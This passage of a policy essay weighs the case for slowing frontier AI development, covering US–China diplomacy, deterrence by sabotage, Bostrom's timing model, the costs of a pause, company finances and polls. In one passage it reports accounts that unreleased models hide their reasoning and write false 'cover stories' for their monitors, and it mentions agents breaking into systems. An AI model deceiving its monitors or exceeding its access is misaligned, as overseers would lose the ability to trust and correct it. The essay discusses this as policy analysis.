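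On 23 September, France convened a UN Security Council session on AI. According to ABC News, Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing and for loss of control. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the beginning of the atomic age.

Britain made the most concrete offer. Miliband announced that when the UK leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, it will put the control of AI at the centre of discussions and seek a single set of global standards. The G20 is a better forum than a group of allies because it includes both the United States and China. But it works by consensus, and the United States rejected new global institutions for AI at the same session.

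China's stated position is friendlier to international rules, but vague. *‘Under human control’* (2026), in The Business Times, reports that Xi, at the White House on 24 September, urged Trump to keep AI under human control. That appeal commits China to nothing until it agrees to let someone check. At the Security Council, China's ambassador warned against forming blocs and defended each country's right to choose its own technology. The open-source models that China promotes also fit badly with a slowdown, since anyone with enough chips can run and improve them without telling an inspector.

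The White House summit produced two new arrangements, according to a White House fact sheet: a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next meeting by November, and a communication channel for incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Nobody has specified which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Analysts told ABC News after the summit that the two countries share a risk, but that competition looms over any cooperation (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

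A working channel between the two governments could still be useful. Baker and colleagues suggest that when evidence of a violation is ambiguous, states should first ask for clarification, then investigate, and only later impose partial penalties or demand that data centres pause. The channel would make that first request much easier. Without it, an incident like OpenAI's in July could look like an attack if the agents broke into a Chinese company.

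Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. This is weak evidence of an agreement, because the report is unconfirmed and gives no details of the guardrails.

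The evidence is better for a narrower agreement on military AI. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that Trump and Xi both wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that Bessent still wanted American laboratories to keep their lead. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

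Rules on AI weapons would also be very hard to check. Harack and colleagues rate them as the least verifiable of the agreements they examine, even after five years of effort, because the weapons move around and no military wants a rival to look inside them. The clearest understanding between the two countries is therefore in the area where inspections help least, and it does not cover automated research.

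Chips remain the main source of friction. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The United States tightened those controls the same week. According to AsiaOne, Trump and Xi are next expected to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Their talks have made an agreement easier to discuss, but have not yet shown that either government wants one, and neither has publicly offered to limit its own AI research or accept inspectors.

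### Deterrence instead of an agreement

If states cannot agree to slow down, they might still deter one another from racing. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), calling it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that tried to seize a decisive lead in AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might start with spying and covert interference, move on to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the project's data centres.

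In the model, the threat of sabotage raises L and lowers G without requiring a treaty or trust. Its supporters think nuclear powers would already behave this way if a rival came close to superintelligence. The threat could also lead to negotiations, since a government that expects sabotage may prefer inspections.

The Cold War comparison is weaker than the name suggests. Mutual assured destruction deters a nuclear attack by threatening retaliation, but sabotage has to come before a rival succeeds, so it rewards striking early. Nonzero treats this same situation as a danger rather than a source of stability, warning that the country in second place might attack the leader.

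The threat also needs a clear line, and automated research has none. A nuclear missile launch would be obvious to everyone, but Anthropic and METR could not agree for months whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold, even with access to the company's data. A foreign intelligence agency would have much less information, so it might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

Sabotage may not work for long. Attackers can destroy a data centre, but they cannot be sure of destroying every copy of a model or the knowledge of how it was trained. If training methods keep improving, the victim could rebuild with fewer chips in a place that is harder to find. Fear of attack would encourage states to hide and scatter their data centres, which would make later inspections harder.

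Deterrence works better as a way to enforce an agreement than as a replacement for one. Baker and colleagues list cyberattacks and military strikes among the possible responses to a serious violation, along with sanctions, export controls and the loss of shared benefits. They hope the threat of these measures would make using them unnecessary. With an agreement, both sides would at least know what counted as a violation, and before anyone decided to attack, inspectors could show that a state had complied.

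## What would a slowdown cost, and what would it buy?

Even if inspectors could enforce a slowdown, it would be worthwhile only if the extra time was worth more than the benefits it delayed. Suppose a one-year delay reduces the value of the future by a fraction c and lowers the chance of losing that future by d. The delay is worthwhile when d exceeds c. For example, if waiting a year loses 1% of the value, it is worth waiting to lower the risk of disaster from 20% to 18%, but not to lower it only to 19.5%.

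This rule is slightly too strict, because a delay loses nothing in the cases where AI would have destroyed the future anyway. If the starting risk is p, d only has to exceed about c × (1 − p). This makes little difference at a risk of 20%, but someone who puts the risk at 95% should accept a delay for a twentieth of the improvement that the stricter rule requires. This helps explain why the most pessimistic people are so willing to wait.

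### What a year's delay costs

The most detailed recent work on this question is *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. The paper counts only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. It assumes that superintelligence, if it goes well, would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

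On these assumptions, launching superintelligence immediately is better than never launching it unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%, since a 3% chance of living 1,400 years is worth about 42 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%.

The 97% figure is easy to misread, because it leaves out the option of waiting. Once waiting is possible, the best delay depends on the starting risk and on how much of the remaining risk safety research removes each year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results:

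| Risk removed each year | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is longest when safety research moves at a moderate pace, because slow research usually makes waiting pointless and very fast research makes a long wait unnecessary. The best delay also depends on how people value future life. With a 20% risk and 10% safety progress, it rises from 8 months to 2.6 years if people discount future years of life by 3% a year. It falls to zero if, in addition to this discounting, life after superintelligence is twice as good as life now.

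The model probably overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes a constant death rate of one person in 40, or 2.5%, a year. The actual rate is about 0.75%, based on Bostrom's figure of about 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year. It is lower because most people alive today are far from old. Using 0.75% in Bostrom's formula raises the best delay in the same example from 8 months to about 11 years, though the true answer would be somewhat shorter because death rates would rise as today's population aged.

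A one-year delay to AI might delay medical progress by less than a year. If new drugs already had to queue for clinical trials, having more of them sooner would mostly lengthen the queue. Doctors and scientists could also keep using existing models during a slowdown, unless the rules took away their computing power.

Economic growth is worth less than longer life in these calculations. If advanced AI raised growth by one percentage point a year, a one-year delay would leave output about 1% lower in each later year, and few people would risk their lives to avoid that loss. Bostrom summarises a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones. In that model, the acceptable risk depends heavily on how quickly extra income becomes less valuable to people as they get richer, and it rises greatly if AI also reduces death rates.

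### Whose future counts

People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about c. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying in a given year, while an 80-year-old might have a 5% chance. A one-year delay that made AI one percentage point safer would therefore benefit the 20-year-old but harm the 80-year-old. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable have more to gain from an early launch, so a policy that gives them priority should move faster.

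Counting future generations, by contrast, makes waiting easier to justify. If humanity could flourish for a million years, starting a year late would lose about a millionth of the total. The main drawback of waiting would then be the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, ended civilisation first. If that chance were 0.1% a year (an invented figure), c would be about 0.1%.

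Even on this longer view, some risk may be worth accepting. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity. Worryingly, the model also implies that people who care only about their own survival should accept more risk than humanity should, so they might respond to better safety techniques by launching sooner.

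Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations, which matter for deciding the best time to launch overall, according to a note with the online version. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (Häggström, in *full speed ahead*) reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing, a position he rejects as abhorrent in present circumstances. His reading is fair for low risks, where launching at once is usually the best choice in the model. At a risk of 50% or more, the best choice is often to wait for years, and Bostrom warns that the results do not by themselves support any particular policy.

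### How much safer a year could make AI

The size of d is the starting risk multiplied by the share of it that a year's work removes. The table below applies the more exact rule to four combinations of these two numbers, each at three values of c.

| Starting risk | Share removed in a year | d | Pays if c is 2.5%? | If c is 0.75%? | If c is 0.1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 0.2 points | No | No | Yes |
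| 20% | 1% | 0.2 points | No | No | Yes |
| 20% | 10% | 2 points | About even | Yes | Yes |
| 50% | 10% | 5 points | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An optimist who thinks AI is already fairly safe and a pessimist who thinks safety research is making no progress can both conclude that a year's delay would do little good. Nobody can measure how safe AI is or how fast safety research is progressing, so estimates of the benefit mostly reflect people's general views about AI.

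The case for more time is clearest where people have to build physical defences, as in the vaccine example from Chan and colleagues. Suppose designing a virus or a vaccine takes 30 days, and testing, making and distributing the vaccine takes another 300. AI that designs both ten times faster would cut the attacker's preparation from 30 days to 3, but the defender's only from 330 to 303. A year's delay would let governments build factories and stockpile protective equipment before they faced that gap.

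Defences against hacking should keep up better because AI can speed up much of the work for both attackers and defenders, though the work that still depends on people can slow defenders down. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, and that the hard part of cyber defence is now fixing such flaws fast enough. OpenAI's Sam Altman has similarly argued for pacing AI to allow "enough time for society to harden" against new capabilities, as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

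Institutions need time too, but a short delay would help them only if they were already preparing. If a verification system takes five years to build, governments would have to start four years before a one-year pause to finish by the end of it. Bostrom also warns that a pause could deprive society of the chance to learn from living with weaker AI. Releasing better models gradually would give courts, schools and regulators more practice than a pause followed by a sudden change.

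### Can safety research use the time?

A common objection to an early pause is that safety researchers need to study the systems they are trying to make safe. Bostrom expects only moderate progress before dangerous AI exists, because nobody yet knows exactly how it will work. Once it exists, researchers could examine it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help with the work. Bostrom calls this a "safety windfall" and divides the period into four stages:

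1. For weeks or months, safety research progresses very fast.
2. For about a year, it stays fast, but the easiest problems are gone.
3. For several years, it falls back to roughly its earlier pace.
4. After that, it becomes very slow, because only fundamental problems remain.

Bostrom concludes that the best plan is often to reach the dangerous level of ability quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026, *Import AI 445*) summarised the idea as slowing down at the very end, and added that this was risky.

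Anthropic's experiment with AI agents on a safety problem gives some support for delaying a slowdown. The agents outdid the human researchers, so more capable models may speed up safety work. Their solution was difficult to apply to full-size models, which suggests that researchers also need to test safety methods on the largest systems.

This objection to pausing is weaker now than it was in 2023. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. According to Mills's sources, some of these models hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Researchers could study that behaviour for a long time without anyone training a larger model, if the companies gave enough of them access.

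Bostrom's plan has a more serious problem when AI does the research. He models launch as a single event, preceded by a safer period in which people can study the system. But much of the danger comes from internal use, so an effective late pause would have to restrict internal use as well as release.

Extra time also has no value for safety if companies spend it on other things. Suppose a company uses 5% of its research chips for safety. If it stops training larger models for a year and changes nothing else, it gets a year of ordinary safety research. If it also moves half of its other research chips to safety, that work gets more than ten times as much compute. Safety research would not go ten times as fast, since it also needs people and good ideas, but the year would almost certainly be worth more than a year in which the chips stayed where they were.

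The length of a pause should also depend on test results. In another version of Bostrom's model, researchers test the system repeatedly, and developers launch sooner if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. The tests are crude. A system with a 10% chance of causing catastrophe passes 90% of the time, and one with a 20% chance passes 80% of the time. Testing still improves the expected outcome, but only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failed test.

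### How a pause could backfire

The calculation so far assumes that a delay makes AI safer. If a pause increased the danger, d would be negative and no value of c could justify pausing.

**Chips and better methods could accumulate during a pause.** Suppose companies stop training larger models for a year but keep buying chips and improving their methods. If their computing power triples and their methods become six times as efficient, they could make an 18-fold jump in effective computing power when the pause ends. The pause would delay a dangerous model they would have built in month 6 until month 12, but it might not delay one they would have built in month 14. Society would also have less experience with the models in between.

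The real build-up would probably be smaller. Companies buy fewer chips if they cannot use them as planned, and some methods are hard to discover without large training runs. Regulators could also lift the limit in steps. If they let effective compute double every month after the pause, companies would need a little over six months to return to the old trend. But regulators would have to enforce those steps when companies were most impatient to resume. Limiting chips and research during the pause would also reduce the build-up, but it would delay more of AI's benefits.

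**Less careful developers could catch up.** Suppose a careful company has an 80% chance of building superintelligence first, with a 10% risk of disaster if it does. Its rival has a 20% chance of being first, with a 20% risk of disaster. The overall risk is 12%. If the careful company pauses, its risk falls to 8%, but the rival's chance of being first rises to 50%. The overall risk rises to 14%. In this example, the pause reduces the overall risk only if the rival's chance of being first stays below one third.

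**Officials could misuse the power to grant permission.** An official could slow every company except a favourite. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, after a one-year exemption that company's models would handle tasks about ten times as long as those of rivals that started at the same level. An exemption for the armed forces could give them a similar lead, and Bostrom warns that it would move AI into secret programmes with less democratic oversight and perhaps less competent safety work.

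**The pause might never end.** Each year, the people in charge might prefer to wait one more year. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. For someone who cares mostly about future generations, the risk of a permanent pause matters far more than a short delay. If a pause lowered the risk of disaster by two percentage points but had a 3% chance of becoming a permanent ban that lost most of the future's value, it would do more harm than good.

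Pausing too early could also discredit the pause's advocates. If nothing bad happened, the public might conclude that the pause had been pointless and reject a later one that was needed.

### Four ways to slow down

These costs depend heavily on who slows down and what they stop doing. The table lists the main differences, some of which are matters of judgement.

| | How much time it could buy | Benefits delayed | Build-up of chips and ideas | Who could gain power |
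|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company pauses | At most its lead, probably months | Few, because rivals continue | Mostly limited to that company | Its rivals |
| One country pauses | At most its lead over other countries | Many, especially at home | Large if chips and research keep growing | Foreign developers, national officials and perhaps the armed forces |
| Leading countries slow down together | Years, if the agreement holds | The most, because nobody makes up the difference | Largest, unless the agreement limits chips and research | The governments and inspectors that run it |
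| Companies redirect resources | Depends on how much they move | The fewest, since existing models spread faster | Chips keep growing, and companies can move them back quickly | The agency that sets the thresholds |

Bostrom finds a pause by the leading company relatively attractive. It needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. But in a close race it provides very little extra time.

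A pause by one country lasts longer and has greater drawbacks. Its value depends on how far behind other countries are and whether they would be less careful. An international agreement could prevent rivals from catching up, but it has the greatest risk of lasting too long, because people who wanted to resume development could not do so in another country. Bostrom suggests a more limited deal, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle. Inspectors could do this fairly easily, but idle data centres cannot serve customers or safety researchers.

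Redirection, IFP's preferred approach, sacrifices the least if the feared acceleration never comes. A hospital, for example, would get more computing power instead of less. But redirection also has the most uncertain effect on risk, because a company could cut its capability research and still improve its models very quickly.

### The pressure to carry on

The companies that would have to slow down have already committed to spending large sums. In an amended stock market filing of November 2026, Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, mainly to expand its computing capacity. It also expects to pay another $150–175 billion for compute outside that total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would need about 13 years of revenue to cover the $895.4 billion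 alone. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that the company is still losing money.

Anthropic does not have to pay all of this at once, and its revenue has been growing quickly. But the commitments make sense only if that growth continues, and customers may expect better models each year. A pause that left chips idle would be very hard to afford. Redirecting the chips would be easier, since they could earn money by serving customers.

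The pressure against a pause extends well beyond the companies, to the politicians who might have to order one. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and that a third of the country's wealth depends on those shares. If those shares fell by 30%, the market would lose about 12% of its value and the country about a tenth of its wealth.

Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are pushing the other way. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, and reported on 24 November that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits before safety. The report does not give the share of employees who hold these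 views, and its sources were anonymous, but those sources had direct knowledge of models that the public cannot examine.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed out that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. That last point is a good answer to employees who want to reserve the best models for the companies' own use, because such a policy would have many of the drawbacks of a slowdown and little of the safety benefit.

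### What the public wants

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey of US adults in which 63% chose "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", with 16% not sure. In an October AP-NORC poll of US adults, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The similar totals do not show that opinion held steady, because far more people gave no opinion in the first poll.

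CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not halt it, although most worried that models would act on their own to harm people. Support for a pause looks stronger in an October 2025 survey of US adults by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for restrictions on AI. Just under two thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI "until safety is proven", and nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Respondents could evidently support both, so the first result does not show that most of them prefer a pause to regulation.

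The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult US citizens in February and March, and 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans gave this answer.

Most of these questions do not mention what people might lose from a slowdown. A Fox News poll of registered voters in December 2025 came closer by offering a choice between a careful approach that managed risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten chose the careful approach. But "careful" is easy to support and could mean anything from more testing to a complete halt. A more useful question would specify the length of the delay and what people might lose by it, such as a year's wait for a new cancer treatment.
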